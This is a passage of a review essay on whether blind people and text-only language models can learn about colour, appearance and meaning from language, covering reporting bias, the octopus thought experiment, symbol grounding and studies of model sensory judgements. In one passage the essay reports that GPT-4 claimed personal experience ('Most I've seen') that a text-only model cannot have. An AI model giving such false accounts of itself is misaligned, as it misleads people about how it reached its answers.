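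The two explanations differ less sharply than they seem to. "Hippo" appears in similar contexts to the names of other large mammals, many of them furry, so a distributional learner might also conclude that hippos have fur. Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2024), in *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*, make the general point that a program with no rules for inference can still pick up the results of other people's inferences from the text it learns from. The furry hippos are therefore strong evidence against the idea that blind people learn mainly by being told, but only weak evidence against distributional learning.

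In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* (2019), Markus Ostarek, Jeroen van Paridon and Guillermo Montero-Melis defended the idea that blind people learn what animals look like mainly from what others tell them. People don't necessarily describe colours, even if colours may be easy to describe. The researchers counted how often colours described the 30 animals in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the animals, the most frequent colour was not the usual one. Elephants, for instance, were described as white more often than grey. Only a quarter of all the descriptions gave an animal its usual colour. If blind people hear so little that is accurate about animal colours, they could rely mainly on what people tell them and still do badly.

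People tend to mention what is unusual or useful and leave out what they expect everyone to take for granted, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. Shoppers talk about green bananas because it matters whether a banana is ripe, but they seldom need to say "yellow banana". A learner who only counted how often each color was mentioned would conclude that bananas are green. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues report in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that some smaller language models make this mistake and that blind people don't seem to. Larger models can overcome the bias. GPT-4, for example, correctly gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. The information is therefore in the text, but a learner may need a great deal of text to find it.

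There is little sign that parents of blind children compensate by describing more of what they see. For *Comparing language input in homes of young blind and sighted children*, Campbell, Righter and colleagues made daylong recordings in the homes of 15 blind and 15 sighted children, most of them under two. According to *Haptic Compensation*, the two groups heard largely similar language, and this held even for highly visual words.

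Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance*, accept the subtitle counts but draw a different conclusion from them. They point out that many of the odd colours came from phrases like "Red Lion Hotel" and "Pink Panther". Blind volunteers varied a lot in how they described their colour piles, but they still gave animals their usual colours more often than unusual ones. People can hear about the Red Lion Hotel without concluding that lions are red. They also understand that "this crow is white" differs in meaning from "crows are black" and that, if anything, it suggests most crows aren't white.

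Reporting bias weakens the case against the idea that people learn colours by being told them, but it is a bigger problem for the idea that they learn colours by tracking which words occur together. To learn the right colour from a remark about a white crow, a listener has to consider why the speaker mentioned it, which requires some grasp of communicative intent.

### Why red is hot

Distributional learning looks more plausible as the source of the colour associations that blind and sighted people share, such as red with heat and blue with cold. In *Learning about color from language* (2025), Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan observe that sighted people could learn some of these by seeing things like glowing embers. In *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* (2021), they had asked where blind people get these associations, and found them in word vectors.

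Reporting bias is less of a problem for learning colour associations, such as red with heat, than for learning the colours of objects. People may call a banana green because that is unusual, but when they call something red-hot they repeat the association itself. A learner can pick it up without knowing why red goes with heat. Still, finding an association in word vectors shows only that people could have learned it from how words are used, not that they did. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* proposes a more direct test, in which experimenters would vary how often a colour and a concept occur together and see whether people's associations change.

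Word vectors also contain much of what blind people know about verbs of light. Lewis and colleagues found that the similarities between vectors for verbs like "twinkle" and "flare" correlated at 0.63 with blind people's ratings and 0.59 with sighted people's. Bao and Hasson (2024), in *Identifying and Interpreting Non-Aligned Human Conceptual Representations Using Language Modeling*, used a program to select, from the 300 numbers in each word's vector, those that best predicted each group's ratings. The selections for the two groups were nearly the same for verbs of light but overlapped less for verbs of motion such as "float" and "bounce", even though blind people know movement from their own bodies. Blind people linked the motion verbs more strongly with social and mental meanings than sighted people did.

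If people without sight rely more on patterns in language, those patterns should predict their answers better than they predict sighted people's. Giraud, Marelli and Nava (2023), in *Embodied language of emotions*, tested this with emotions. They telephoned 31 Italians born blind, 32 who had gone blind later, 32 with partial sight and 31 with full sight, and asked where in the body they felt each of 15 emotions, such as anger, pride and fear. They then measured how close each emotion word was to the words for body parts in a set of Italian word vectors. This closeness correlated with people's answers at 0.38 for people born blind and 0.29 for sighted people.

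The difference is real but small, and its cause is unclear. The answers of people with partial sight had the highest correlation with the word vectors, 0.40, which is odd if relying on language makes up for missing sight. In a second analysis, which allowed for some emotions and body parts coming up more often than others, only the people born blind differed reliably from the sighted group. The four groups' answers also correlated much more strongly with one another, at more than 0.79, than with the word vectors. Everyone in the study could feel fear in their own body, so language was never their only source of information.

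Anceresi and colleagues found a similar small difference in how quickly people recognise words. They reanalysed an experiment in which 21 people blind from early life and 21 sighted people heard real and made-up adjectives and decided as fast as they could which were real. Both groups were quicker with words that have close neighbours among the word vectors, and this effect was larger in the blind group. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and recognising a word is very different from knowing what something looks like. But the result suggests that blind people are at least as sensitive as sighted people to the patterns that distributional learning depends on.

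### Guessing what the maker wanted

Fairy tale books usually have more colours than instruction manuals. A blind person might know this because someone told her, but she could also work it out by thinking about who the books are for. Miriam Hauptman, Sophia Keil, Barbara Landau and Marina Bedny tested whether people born blind reason this way. They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults to guess how many colours 60 manufactured objects were likely to have.

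The researchers used 30 pairs of objects, matched roughly by shape. In each pair, having many colours helped one object serve its purpose but was irrelevant or distracting for the other. For example, they paired fruit sweets, which come in several colours to signal their flavours, with mild painkillers, which don't need to vary in colour. A separate group of 20 sighted people rated how useful it was for each object to have many colours. The main volunteers didn't know about these ratings, and made their first guesses before learning what else the researchers would ask.

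Blind and sighted people both gave more colours to the objects that benefited from them, and by the same amount. Their guesses closely followed the usefulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.82 for blind people and 0.84 for sighted. When naming colours, both groups chose bright ones like red and blue more often for objects such as fairy tale books, and black and white more often for objects such as manuals.

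The correlation of 0.82 doesn't prove that blind people inferred anything. Sighted people's guesses followed usefulness just as closely, and many of them were remembering objects they had seen. Manufacturers use more colours where colours help, so anyone with accurate information would produce a high correlation, even if they had memorised that information one object at a time.

The volunteers' explanations are better evidence. One sighted person said of fairy tale books, "The ones we own are colorful." A blind person said the books are for children, and colours grab a child's attention. Another blind person thought an instruction manual would have a single colour so it was easy to find among other booklets, which is sensible even if real manuals vary. People can invent a reason after guessing, but these reasons fit with the earlier experiment on invented gems and gadgets, where nobody could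 have memorised the answers.

Blind people thus infer what these objects look like from what they know about other people's purposes, which sighted people can't see either. To guess how colourful a sweet is, they consider what its maker was trying to achieve and how the colours would help the person choosing it.

Blind people's guesses did not match sighted people's perfectly. A typical sighted person's guesses correlated at 0.72 with the average of a separate sighted group, while a typical blind person's correlated at 0.59. The gap was wider when Hauptman and colleagues looked only at the difference in colours within each pair, such as how many more colours people gave the fairy tale book than the manual. On that measure, the averages of the two sighted groups correlated at 0.86, but the blind and sighted averages correlated at only 0.51. Sighted people were probably drawing on memories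 of particular objects, which reasoning about purposes can't replace.

The researchers gave the same task to a version of GPT-4 that they describe as text-only. Like people, it assigned more colours to objects that benefit from them, and the difference was about as large. But its guesses correlated at only 0.50 with those of a typical blind or sighted person, and it gave scrapbooking tape far more colours than people did. Its explanation for the instruction manual began "Most I've seen", which can't be true of a text-only model, so its explanations are not good evidence of how it reached its answers.

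On the differences within pairs, GPT-4's answers had a correlation of 0.60 with blind people's but only 0.23 with sighted people's. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways, because blind people's answers resembled sighted people's and GPT-4's did not. Yet GPT-4's answers were slightly closer to blind people's than sighted people's were, as one might expect if GPT-4 and blind people had both learned about these objects from language. The 0.23 comes from only 30 pairs, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to about 0.5. The results don't show whether GPT-4 had anything like a theory of why makers use colour or had learned from enough descriptions of books and sweets to answer without one.

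### Which mechanism for which fact

Some facts about appearance are arbitrary, so people can't infer them. Most blind people know that American school buses are yellow. Someone might work out that a school bus should be easy to see, but not that it should be yellow rather than orange. The best-supported explanation is that people learn such facts by being told. Reporting bias, the tendency to leave obvious things unsaid, helps explain why many blind people haven't learned the colours of bananas or polar bears. Distributional learning, which relies on patterns in how words are used together, is the most plausible explanation for associations such as red with heat, although researchers haven't yet shown directly that people learn them that way.

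The evidence suggests that people born blind infer how something looks when its appearance depends on its kind or purpose, such as whether an animal has feathers, whether two cars will match, or how many colours a sweet comes in. They agree with sighted people about these things even when nobody is likely to have told them the answer, and they can extend what they know to objects that researchers have just invented.

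But Ostarek and colleagues are right that inference needs something to start from. A blind person can work out that fairy tale books are colourful only if she already knows that bright colours attract children, which is a fact about sighted people's minds. Hauptman and colleagues consider it an open question how people build such theories from what they hear.

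## The octopus thought experiment and the case that text carries no meaning

People born blind use words to learn about sight, but they learned those words with the help of their other senses and the people around them. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) concluded that a learner that has only text could not learn meaning at all. They illustrated the argument with a thought experiment about an octopus.

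Two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and talk by telegraph over an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A talked about ropes and nails. A is satisfied, but only because she assumes that someone has understood her. The octopus could not build the catapult, or even pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't help. GPT-2, a language model from 2019,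 answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

The bear is the weakest part of the story, because the octopus had read only two people's messages. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) asks what would happen if the octopus had also spent twenty years tapping the transatlantic internet cable, where it would have read a great deal about bears. Bender and Koller thought that giving sensible advice about bears required matching words accurately to real things, but chatbots trained on text alone have been doing it for years. Bender and Koller were therefore wrong about what a text-only system could write. But good advice about bears doesn't show that the octopus could find a coconut, and they also said that the amount of text makes no difference to their main argument.

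### The argument behind the story

Bender and Koller call the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, its form. They define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of communicative intents. For example, the relation pairs "Open the window!" with the intent of getting someone to open a window. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. The argument then runs as follows:

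1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which concern things outside language.
2. Text shows a learner the expressions but not the intents.
3. Nobody can learn a relation by seeing only one side of it.

It follows that nobody can learn meaning from text alone. Bender and Koller also imagine training a model on English text and a huge collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and asking it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit the test would be ridiculous, but say that is their point, because the training data lack what the model would need to pass it.

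Bender and Koller also draw on how children learn. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't pick up German from it, and babies can learn to tell Mandarin sounds apart when they hear them from a person in the room, but not from a recording. This is weak evidence about language models, however, because models do learn German grammar from text alone, whereas the Dutch children didn't learn it from television.

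Researchers were divided over the argument. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2022 survey of people working on language processing, in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Harnad's dictionary

Bender and Koller were restating a problem that Stevan Harnad had posed thirty years earlier in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. He thought this would be hard but perhaps possible for someone learning Chinese as a second language, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts in much the same way by drawing on another language and their knowledge of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language.

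Harnad's solution was to connect some words directly to the senses and build the rest from those. Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra on first seeing one. The word "zebra" gets its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". Locke had made a similar point about rainbows.

Harnad and his colleagues later estimated how many words need this direct grounding. They treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to the words it helps define, and looked for the smallest set of words whose removal would leave no loops. A reader who knew that set could learn every other word from definitions alone. In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad puts its size at about 1,000 words and adds that many different sets would work. He warns that dictionaries are meant for adults, so children probably don't learn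 language from such a set and surely ground many more words than the minimum.

In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad argues that grounding requires a robot with human abilities to sense and act, because learning a category means learning to do the right thing with its members. For example, a castaway learns which mushrooms are edible by trying them and suffering the consequences. Like a dictionary, a language model can explain mushrooms to a reader who already knows what "brown" and "spotted" refer to. But Harnad thinks the model itself has no grounding and "cheats" by recombining what grounded people have written.

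Harnad is right that definitions alone cannot connect words to anything beyond other words, but it doesn't follow that only a body can. His critics propose other ways to connect words to the world, and some deny that meaning requires such a connection.

### Meaning without a link to the world

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) observes that Bender and Koller's argument is convincing on some common definitions of meaning but not on others. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition that the argument depends on. They point out that "justice" means something although nobody can point to it, and that people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on what stamps look like. A piece of clear glass or a barcode would be a stamp if people paid for it and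 attached it to a letter to get it delivered.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that the meaning of "postage stamp" lies mainly in its relations to concepts such as payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call this a concept's role. They think a model can learn this role from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. They compare this to working out gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produced. They also mention AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It was never given zinc ions, yet it often arranges a protein around exactly the place where one belongs.

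Two papers qualify this reply. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that theories of this kind traditionally require a thinker to be sensitive to what follows from what, so a model must do more than place "stamp" near "letter". *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even a theory based on inference requires some contact with the world, to connect seeing a cat with the word "cat", and words with the actions they lead to.

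Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. They concede that the octopus lacks part of the concept *coconut*, including what coconuts look like. The missing part may be small for words like "promise" and "excuse", but for "scarlet" it is most of what Locke was asking about.

### Matching words to colours

A learner may be able to work out what words refer to from how the words relate to one another. Suppose the octopus has read enough to estimate how different three colours look to people. It puts red and orange 2 units apart, red and blue 5, and orange and blue 6. It then comes ashore and sees three unlabelled patches of colour. Patches A and B look 6 units apart to it, A and C 5, and B and C 2.

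The two closest patches, B and C, must be red and orange, so A is blue. Orange is further from blue than red is, and B is further from A than C is, so B is orange and C is red. The octopus has labelled all three colours correctly, although nobody has pointed to one and named it.

With more colours, a computer can do the same by searching for the matching $\pi$ of words to patches that minimises

$$\sum_{i<j}\left(d_{ij}-e_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2,$$

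where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two colour words and $e_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$ is the distance between the patches assigned to them.

The method fails when the pattern is symmetrical. If six colours are spaced evenly around a wheel in the order red, orange, yellow, green, blue and violet, there are 720 ways to assign the words to the patches. Twelve of them fit perfectly, because turning the wheel or flipping it over leaves every distance unchanged. If someone tells the octopus which patch is red, two assignments remain, the correct one and its mirror image, which swaps orange with violet and yellow with blue. Also telling it which patch is orange would rule out the mirror image, but telling it which is green would not, because green lies opposite red and stays in the same place in both.

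Real colours are less symmetrical than this. Strong yellows are much lighter than strong blues, for instance, which rules out the mirror image. Text also connects colours to other things, such as blood and snow. So a learner may need only a few labels, and Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that a handful of examples is enough to match a text model's colours to real ones.

Anders Søgaard has used this kind of reasoning against Bender and Koller. According to Xie and Alanwar's *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), he argues that learners can probably recover what words refer to from raw text, because patterns in how words occur together are stable across languages and across words and images. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) adds that the octopus story is most persuasive to someone who already assumes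 that only a causal or informational link can connect words to things.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes two experiments in matching language to images. In one, Aho and colleagues gave a program some words already paired with images, then two new words and two new images to match. It was right about 80% of the time when given 21 paired concepts and about 90% when given 83, compared with 50% for guessing. In the other, Schnaus and colleagues matched language models to vision models without paired examples. Their method sorted images into ten categories with 51% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

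The second result is close to Bender and Koller's "ridiculous" test with unconnected text and photographs. Sorting pictures into ten categories is much easier than counting jumping dogs, and the method misclassified almost half of the pictures. But the result shows that text and images contain information about how they correspond even when nobody has linked them. Ramidi and Scharp warn that this shared pattern may exist because humans on Earth produced all the data, so it might not extend to a learner very different from us.

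The octopus could match colour words to colours only after it had seen the colours, and a text-only model never sees them. The experiments therefore show that text can prepare a learner to recognise things it later encounters, which is weaker than showing that the learner already knows what its words refer to.

The octopus does share part of its environment with the islanders, though. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), a set of teaching materials, asks students how the octopus might use daylight and tides to work out which words refer to them, and then work up to discussing physics. It also asks whether mathematical constants could play the same role. A text-only model can't observe tides, but a learner that can calculate might recognise the digits of $\pi$ in text.

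### How much assertions can teach

Bender and Koller extend their argument to programming languages, claiming that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub could not learn what the programs do, because the code doesn't include the results of running it. Critics replied that it often does, because programmers write tests that assert what a piece of code should produce. For example, one line might set $x$ to 3 and a later line assert that $x$ equals 3. Bender and Koller accept that these tests could help, but count them as a partial form of grounding. Ordinary text also contains assertions, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns".

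Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied mathematically how much a learner could learn about meaning from assertions. Their learner can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It must use the answers to build a representation of each expression that lets it judge, without further questions, whether any two expressions have the same value in any context. They call this emulating meaning, and it doesn't require the learner to know what the values are.

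Assertions are enough if every expression has the same value wherever it appears. In arithmetic, for example, $2+2$ is always 4. The learner can list all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order, find the first one equal to $2+2$, and use that string's position to represent $2+2$. It would get the same position for $3+1$.

They may not be enough if an expression's value depends on context. Merrill and colleagues imagine a program that reports whether a number $n$ is less than a secret number $M$, which might be infinite. If $M$ is infinite, the report is always "True". The learner can check as many numbers as it likes, but only a finite number of them. If the largest number it checked was $n_q$, then $M$ could be $n_q+1$, and every answer so far would have been the same.

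The proof is correct, but it shows less about text than it seems to. A learner who could run the program would be just as stuck, because each run also tests only one number, and being able to see wouldn't help either. The definition also requires perfect judgement in every context, which no human speaker has. The difficulty largely disappears if the numbers have an upper limit. If they can't exceed a million, about twenty well-chosen questions will find $M$. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold.

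In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested the idea by training small models on a made-up logical language. The training text consisted of pairs of sentences with the same truth value, joined by an equals sign. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity, to predict whether two new sentences had the same truth value. The probe was right 98.8% of the time for a model trained to predict the next symbol. Its accuracy fell to 79.9% when the researchers changed the language so that a symbol's value could depend on its surroundings.

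The probe also did no better than guessing unless the training text included statements that a sentence equals itself. People rarely write down anything so obvious, just as they rarely mention that a banana is yellow, so models may learn less from ordinary text than its size suggests.

Learning from text alone does teach a model something about which sentences imply others. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the probabilities language models give to sentences can be used to predict whether one sentence implies another, well above chance but imperfectly. The pattern was the reverse of what their theory predicted, because the theory had not properly accounted for how much people repeat themselves.

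### Reference through other people

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a model's internal states need a link to the world, but think people can provide it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* sets two conditions for this link. First, a state must carry information about a thing through some chain of causes. Second, a history of selection must give the state the job of carrying that information. Text can supply the chain of causes, since people write that Canberra is the capital of Australia because it is. Coelho Mollo and Millière point especially to training on human feedback as the source of selection. If raters prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney", training strengthens whatever in the model produced the true answer.

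This is a reasonable account of how a model without a body could refer to Canberra. It works less well when raters prefer answers that merely sound right, because training then selects for those answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that the model understands anything.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, require even less for a word to refer. Suppose ants crawling in the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student named Luke texts you the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, since Gödel proved it. Although this mistaken belief is all Luke knows of Peano, his use of the name still refers to Peano through the community he got it from, just as most people's use of "Obama" refers to Obama.

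Words for kinds of things work the same way. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms because they rely on experts who can. Mandelkern and Linzen also retell Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, where a liquid that looks and behaves just like water has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone knew the chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same conclusions about "water", so matching structure could not distinguish the two words. They would still have referred to different liquids because each word had a different history.

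The central question is whether a language model belongs to such a community, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave it open. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that a model can't refer in this way because words need the right kind of intentions behind them and a model has none. The paper also rejects the reply based on conceptual roles, though it allows that people can gain knowledge from what models write. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that a small child has at most a faint, implicit intention to use words as others do, yet we don't doubt that the child's words refer.

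They end with an imagined person, Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber, connected to the world only by a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!", most people would think he meant it. Izzy resembles the being without senses that Chalmers thought could still reason and learn from what others told it. But Izzy has a human brain, which evolved in creatures with senses, so our confidence that he means what he writes may not extend to a language model.

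By Mandelkern and Linzen's standard, the octopus's word "coconut" might well refer to coconuts, as Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, but this doesn't help the octopus find a coconut. Mandelkern and Linzen note that they are asking whether a model's words refer, whereas Bender and Koller asked whether a model can learn what those words refer to.

### What blind people's knowledge rules out

People born blind understand "sparkle" and "peek" much as sighted people do, so not every word needs its own sensory grounding.

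Harnad never claimed that every word must be grounded directly in perception. In his example, someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" from experience can learn "zebra" from a description that combines them. Blind people's knowledge of colour goes further than this account suggests. Nobody can build "red" in the same way from words for sounds and textures, as Locke argued, yet some blind people correctly place red between orange and violet. They know the colour by its relations to others, which fits Piantadosi and Hill's account of meaning better than it fits a chain of definitions.

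It could still be true that *some* words need direct grounding. A blind woman who hears that red is a hot colour has felt heat. When someone tells her that stop signs are red so that drivers will notice them, she knows what it is to notice something and to stop. She may have no direct grounding for any colour word, but she has it for thousands of other words, and people have corrected her use of them since she was small. If many different sets of 1,000 words could support the rest of a language, her set could presumably leave out colour words.

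Her success therefore can't show whether a learner needs any directly grounded words. Only a learner with none, such as a text-only model, could show that. Harnad would dismiss good answers in words as cheating, so a better test would be to give the model a camera, but no labelled pictures, and see whether it could find the coconut.

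## What text-only models recover of human sensory experience

A text-only model learns words without seeing, hearing or touching anything, which makes it the kind of learner needed to test the arguments about the octopus thought experiment. Researchers can check whether the colours, smells and textures it treats as similar are the ones people find similar, but they can't check whether it experiences anything like what people do when they see scarlet.

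### Comparing two maps

Take the octopus's three colours again: people put red and orange 2 units apart, red and blue 5, and orange and blue 6. A researcher can get the model's version by asking it for the same ratings, or by measuring the distances between its vectors for the three words. Say those distances are 0.1 for red and orange, 0.4 for red and blue, and 0.3 for orange and blue. The units differ, so the researcher compares only the order. Ranked from closest to furthest, the three pairs come 1, 2, 3 for people and 1, 3, 2 for the model. Their rank correlation is

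$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6(0+1+1)}{3(9-1)} = 0.5,$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$. If the model had put orange further from blue than red is, the correlation would have been 1.

A random ordering of three pairs would match perfectly one time in six, so real studies use many more pairs. Researchers call the method representational similarity analysis. It suits neural networks because they can use it without knowing what any single number in a vector stands for.

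Two similarity structures can correlate well and still differ greatly. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* describes a stricter test, in which a computer matches two structures without using labels. GPT-4's structure matched that of people with typical colour vision at a rate of 91.4%, and GPT-3.5's at 11.8%. Distances in RGB, the system screens use to mix colours, correlated with people's judgements at 0.60 but matched at a rate of only about 5%.

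### Colours, directions and six senses

In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that language models arranged colour words internally in a way that resembled how people perceive the colours. In 2022, Patel and Pavlick showed that text-only models could generalise concepts such as left and right well enough to reason about navigation. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) cites both results as signs that text carries some of the structure of the physical world.

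In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to judge the similarity of pairs of stimuli from six datasets on human perception, including colour, taste and timbre. They describe the results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. If a model trained only on text gets a judgement right, the information must be in the text, but a better learner might also find information that the model missed.

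Text on the internet also includes hex codes, such as #FFA500 for orange, which web designers use to specify colours. Each pair of characters gives an amount of red, green or blue. Mukherjee and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* that these codes appear in web pages alongside ordinary writing about whatever the page shows. A text-only model can therefore learn about thousands of shades that have no everyday name. Treating the codes as numbers would not be enough, because they are RGB values, and RGB failed the matching test. But people born blind don't learn about colour by reading millions of hex codes, so a model's success with colour doesn't show how much conversation can teach.

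### Words, senses and muscles

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word stands for through each of six senses, including the sense of what is going on inside the body, and through actions of the legs, arms, mouth, torso and head.

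The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, the same instructions as people had received, except for one phrase. When asked how much "you" experience a flower by smelling, a model would reply that it had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" do.

All four models' average ratings of how good or bad a word is correlated strongly with people's, at 0.93 for GPT-4, 0.90 for GPT-3.5, 0.87 for Gemini and 0.78 for PaLM. Correlations were generally weaker for the senses and movement, although GPT-4 reached 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions.

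Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with one person less than two people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of qualities for which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Model | Non-sensory qualities (out of 7) | Senses (out of 6) | Parts of the body (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

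The results of representational similarity analysis were less clear-cut. For each word, the researchers combined the ratings of one kind into a vector, so "pasta" could be closer to "noodles" than to "roses" even though pasta and roses both have a strong smell. All four models matched people worst, or close to worst, on movement. For the two GPT models, the match was about 0.2 lower for movement than for non-sensory qualities, but only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for the senses. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both.

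Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why models have trouble with movement, though their data can't distinguish between them. People may seldom write about which parts of the body they use, so a model would have little to learn from. Alternatively, concepts of action may depend on having acted, as some evidence from people with damage to the brain's motor areas suggests.

The Lancaster question is also an odd measure of sensory knowledge, because it asks how much people use a sense rather than what they perceive with it. A model could correctly rate "rose" high for smell without knowing how roses smell. This makes the low scores harder to attribute to the model's inability to smell. Plenty of text mentions that people smell flowers, so GPT-3.5 may have done badly because it was a weak model.

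### Telling a model to see

Single-number ratings could also underestimate what a model has learned from text, if some of it only appears when the model writes at length. Wang, Isola and Cheung tested this with Qwen3, a family of text-only models. They gave the largest model 1,024 captions of pictures from Wikipedia and told it to imagine seeing what the caption described, to imagine hearing it, or neither. The model then wrote 128 more tokens, and the researchers averaged its internal activity as it wrote.

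They compared this activity with that of DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, which received the pictures themselves. For each caption $i$, they found its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other captions in the language model, $N_k(i)$, and the $k$ nearest neighbours of its picture in the vision model, $N'_k(i)$. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

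$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(i)\cap N'_k(i)|}{k}.$$

If three of a caption's ten nearest neighbours are also neighbours of its picture, that caption scores 0.3.

Telling a text-only model to see raised its overlap with a vision model and, in a matching test with captions of sounds, lowered its overlap with a model trained on sound. Telling it to hear did the opposite. The instructions helped only once the model had started writing, and they helped larger models more.

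One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a dish. With no instruction, the model wrote about the dish's origin, and the caption's neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a Korean–Chinese cultural centre. When the model was told to see, it described fried rice, omelette and sauce, and the neighbours were other plates of food.

Adding ten random visual words to each caption reduced the overlap, so the gain depends on visual details that suit the scene, which the model must have learned from text. Wang and colleagues conclude that text alone can give a model perceptually grounded representations. A more modest reading is that the model's internal activity reflected the description it had written. A person born blind who knew the recipe could also say that the dish is rice in an omelette. The practical benefit was small. When a Qwen3 model answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about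 pictures from captions alone, telling it to imagine seeing them raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 67.1%.

### What comes to mind unasked

Telling a model to see makes a difference because models don't always use what they have learned. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) measured this in *The Grounding Gap* with abstract words such as "justice", which people seem to understand partly through feelings and remembered situations. They repeated an experiment in which people listed whatever came to mind for each word. The instructions included "hug, friends, joy, sun" as sample answers for "sympathy".

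The researchers tested 21 models, including leading multimodal ones, on 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers from people and models into four kinds: sensory or motor, feelings and internal states, social, and verbal association. For each kind, they measured how well its share of a model's answers to each noun correlated with its share of people's answers, then averaged the four correlations. No model scored above 0.38, while two separate groups of people would score about 0.97 against each other. The nouns were translated from German, which might explain part of the gap, but a second experiment with other words and categories gave almost the same result, with scores of at most 0.37 for models and 0.92 for people.

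The models listed about as many sensory and motor properties as people did, though often for different words. They fell short most clearly on feelings and internal states, which made up about a third of people's answers but 14% of those from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 8% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly half of these models' answers were verbal associations, compared with about a quarter of people's.

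Models did much better when researchers asked them directly for ratings than when they asked for free lists. The models rated how strongly each of 751 nouns relates to 14 things, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87. Larger models did better at rating but not at listing. For 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing.

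A model can evidently learn that an abstract word is associated with feeling and still not mention feeling unless asked about it. Similarly, blind volunteers who could name the colours of fruit did not use colour to sort it. A rating question specifies which kind of information matters, but with an open question, as with most real requests, the learner has to decide.

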